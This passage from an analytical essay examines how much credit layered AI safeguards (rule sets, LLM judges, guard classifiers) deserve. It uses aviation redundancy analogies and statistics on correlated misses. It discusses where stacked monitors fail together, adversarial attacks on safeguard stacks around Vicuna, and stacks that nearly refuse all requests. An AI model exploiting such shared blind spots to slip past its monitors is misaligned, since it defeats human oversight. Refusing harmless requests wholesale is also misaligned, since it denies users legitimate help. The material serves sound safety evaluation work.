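The rules and a judge together keep nearly all of the credit for redundancy. Each layer needs two more clean trials than it would if the layers were independent. In a typical pair of judges, each must miss no more than about 2.3% of cases, so the developer needs 132 clean trials for each judge instead of 29.

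These figures assume that phi stays the same as the layers improve, but it can rise or fall. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, phi was about 0.28. If the developer eliminates all misses on easy requests, each layer's miss rate falls from 10% to 8.4%, but the joint miss rate barely changes and phi rises to about 0.37. If the developer instead reduces the miss rate on hard requests from 42% to 10%, phi falls to about 0.03 and the joint miss rate to about 0.2%.

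Yang's extra rules for cloud computing were a real example of the less helpful kind of improvement. They added nothing to any set of three judges. On the unfamiliar set of actions, the range of phi between the rules and the four judges rose from −0.01–0.18 to 0.08–0.27 in the lenient count, but the number of joint misses stayed the same. A developer who had measured phi before adding the rules would have expected an improvement that did not happen.

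Combining results from two layers can also reduce confidence. Suppose a developer uses test results to calculate an upper limit on each layer's miss rate with 95% confidence. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the developer can be only 90% confident that both are correct. Being 95% confident in the pair requires 97.5% confidence in each limit, which raises the number of clean trials needed per layer from 29 to 36, or from 132 to 162.

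The developer can avoid this loss by fixing the pass mark in advance. If each layer must complete 29 trials without a miss, a layer that misses more than 10% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing. The pair then also has less than a 5% chance, since both layers must pass. This protects the claim about the two miss rates but doesn't account for uncertainty about phi.

### Why proving independence uses up the saving

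The 29-trial shortcut depends on phi being close to zero. Trials in which neither layer misses anything can't show that it is, because they leave the tester no misses to correlate. To measure phi, the tester has to run the same cases through both layers until there are enough misses to compare.

If two layers each miss 10% of cases, independently of each other, a tester who runs 560 cases through both should see about 56 misses from each layer and about six cases that both miss. From six joint misses in 560 cases, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is at most about 2.1%. Yang had 560 cases and could not establish that the rules were independent of any of his judges.

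Testing the assembled stack directly takes fewer cases and requires no estimate of phi. If the stack gets through 299 independent trials without a miss, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its joint miss rate is at most 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of layers, so adding a second layer doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

Each of the two layers can still be weaker than a single layer would have to be. If each misses 2.4% of cases, each has about an even chance of passing a 29-trial test, whether or not the two miss the same cases. The 299-trial test of the assembled stack can distinguish a stack that deserves credit from one that does not, because the stack has an 84% chance of passing if the misses are independent but only a 4% chance if they are correlated with a phi of 0.43.

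A stack is likely to pass only if its true joint miss rate is much lower than the 1% the test is meant to establish. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the stack has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester uses groups of ten similar requests with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the tester would need about 1,645 trials instead of 299, according to the handbook's correction for material batches. This is only a rough estimate, because the handbook uses the correction for strength measurements.

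*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much confidence an assessor should have in software when the tests may not be independent. Wrongly assuming independence can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, although in some situations it makes almost no difference. A record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with some. One possible explanation is that a tester who repeated nearly the same easy test many times would also see a long run of passes.

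A 1% joint miss rate may be too high for the most severe harms, and stricter targets require many more trials. A target of one miss in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. Automated testing could handle that number, but finding so many different realistic cases would be difficult. A target of one miss in a billion would take about three billion trials, or 95 years at one trial a second.

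In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue against assuming that separately written programs fail independently and multiplying their failure probabilities at such extreme levels of reliability. They argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption at those levels, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. This NASA work concerns software on which lives depend, and its argument does not rule out measuring joint miss rates of around 1%.

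### Three rules for giving credit

A developer or regulator could multiply the layers' miss rates, count only the best layer as if the stack were a single load path, or credit only the performance measured in a test of the assembled stack. The next table applies each rule to stacks from the two studies, using the lenient count for Yang's results.

| Stack | Multiply the miss rates | Count only the best layer | Measure the stack |
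|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Yang's judges | 1.1% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Yang's rules and one judge | 1.4% | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| Six safeguards around Vicuna, without the guard classifier | 14% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven safeguards around Vicuna | 0.4% | 3% | 2% |

Each of Yang's layers evaluated proposed actions without access to the other layers' verdicts, so combining the verdicts shows what the stack would have done with those actions. The safeguards around Vicuna could affect one another, so Alotaibi and Ahmed had to attack the assembled stack.

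#### Multiply the miss rates

Multiplying miss rates gives the right answer when misses are independent, and the best case for it here is the pair of rules and a judge. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this arithmetic "the right starting point". In one of their examples, which uses rates assumed for illustration, a model refuses 60% of attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 6% of attempts getting through.

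Darapaneni and colleagues support the rule only with qualifications. They warn that layers can fail together if they come from the same model family or share a blind spot for a language. For example, an input classifier and an output classifier might both fail to understand Telugu written in another script. An attacker may also exploit a connection between two models that the developer meant to keep separate. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite less cautious practical guidance, which recommends stacking defences because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated.

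The main objection to multiplying the miss rates is that the result is too low whenever the misses overlap. The error can be large, as it was for the two judges and the six safeguards around Vicuna, and the developer can't detect it from the separate miss rates.

Multiplication can still help a developer find kinds of harm that only one layer can stop. In the same book's example, the model and both filters stop none of the attempts to retrieve a document the user has no right to see. Only access control on the document stops these attempts, and it misses 2%. Although the stack has five layers, it is a single load path for this kind of harm, like a spar cap at a cut-out. An AI stack would therefore need a separate decision about credit for each kind of harm.

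#### Treat the stack as a single load path

Under this rule, one layer has to meet the 1% standard by itself, with 299 trials without a miss, and the others earn no credit. The developer doesn't need to know phi, because two layers that judge the same request without affecting each other can't both miss more often than the better one does alone.

The best evidence for this rule is that none of Alotaibi and Ahmed's four pairs of safeguards did better than its stronger member. The main objection is that it ignores real protection. Adding Yang's rules to a judge reduced the miss rate from 10.5% to 1.3%, yet the added layer would earn no credit. A developer who gets no credit for a second layer also has less reason to add one.

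The best layer may also change with the adversary, since the guard classifier's miss rate rose from 3% to 19% under a second adversary.

The rule is exactly right in the limiting case where layers always miss the same cases, as in Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques that always fail together. Neither study proposes it as a general policy.

#### Credit only what the assembled stack shows

Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed also favour measuring the assembled stack, and regard an estimate built from separate tests as a best case. The six safeguards around Vicuna provide the strongest support for measuring the whole stack, because even the more careful estimate from their separate tests was too low. Aviation's software guidelines in 2001 likewise gave credit for separately written programs only where a company had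 demonstrated the benefit.

The main objection is that each result applies to one stack, one set of cases and one kind of adversary. Alotaibi and Ahmed even treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system. A developer that updates its safeguards every few weeks could spend a lot of time repeating tests.

A good result also doesn't show that the stack is redundant, because one layer may be providing almost all the protection, as the guard classifier did around Vicuna.

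### What evidence would justify partial credit

A developer could start by giving every layer the same cases and counting how many of one layer's misses another layer catches. In Yang's lenient count, one judge missed 59 of 560 actions. A second judge caught 30 of those 59, and the rules caught 52.

| Layers | Misses in 560 actions | Highest miss rate consistent with the results, at 95% confidence |
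|---|---|---|
| One judge | 59 | About 13% |
| Two judges | 29 | About 7% |
| One judge and the rules | 7 | About 2.3% |

Both additions earn some credit by this measure, and the rules earn much more. Neither pair reaches 1%, so neither would justify the full aviation concession. The figures apply only to actions like those Yang tested, and only when no attacker is adapting to the layers. For safeguards against harmful requests, the developer would also need the unprotected model's results on the same cases.

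The developer should then switch off each layer in turn and attack the layers that remain. The standard could be lower for a damaged stack than for an intact one, just as a damaged aircraft structure only has to carry limit load. For example, a three-layer stack might have to miss at most 1% of cases when complete and at most 10% with any one layer disabled. The developer would need 299 clean trials of the whole stack and 29 of each of the three damaged versions, or 386 in all.

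The B-basis percentage would then set a minimum for the damaged stack, and the complete stack would still have to pass its own test. The stack around Vicuna would fail by a wide margin, because switching off the guard classifier raised the stack's miss rate to 57%. That classifier would have to meet the standard for a single load path, with no credit for the six safeguards around it.

Each damaged version needs its own search for attacks, because an attacker who knows that a layer is missing can try requests that would never have worked against the full stack. The developer should also test more than one way of losing a layer, since the 707-300 tailplane survived a missing pin but not a break in the chord. An AI layer can stop responding, run on the wrong model, or keep giving verdicts after an attacker has learned to fool it.

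Credit should also depend on how quickly the developer would notice that a layer had failed. If nobody checks which model is answering, an unrequested model switch like the one in Yang's study could leave a stack running for weeks with a weaker layer than the one that passed the tests.

The tests should include at least two different kinds of adversary, and the credit should rest on the higher miss rate. The developer would also have to report how many harmless requests the stack refused. Otherwise, a stack could pass all 299 harmful cases by refusing everything, as the full stack around Llama-2 nearly did. If referrals to a person count as catches, the tests should include that person.

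Finally, the credit would need to be temporary. A new model, a replaced classifier or a different order of layers would end it immediately, and the developer would have to repeat the tests. Even without such a change, the credit should lapse after a fixed period, like an aeroplane's limit of validity, because users and attackers will be making requests that the original tests did not cover.
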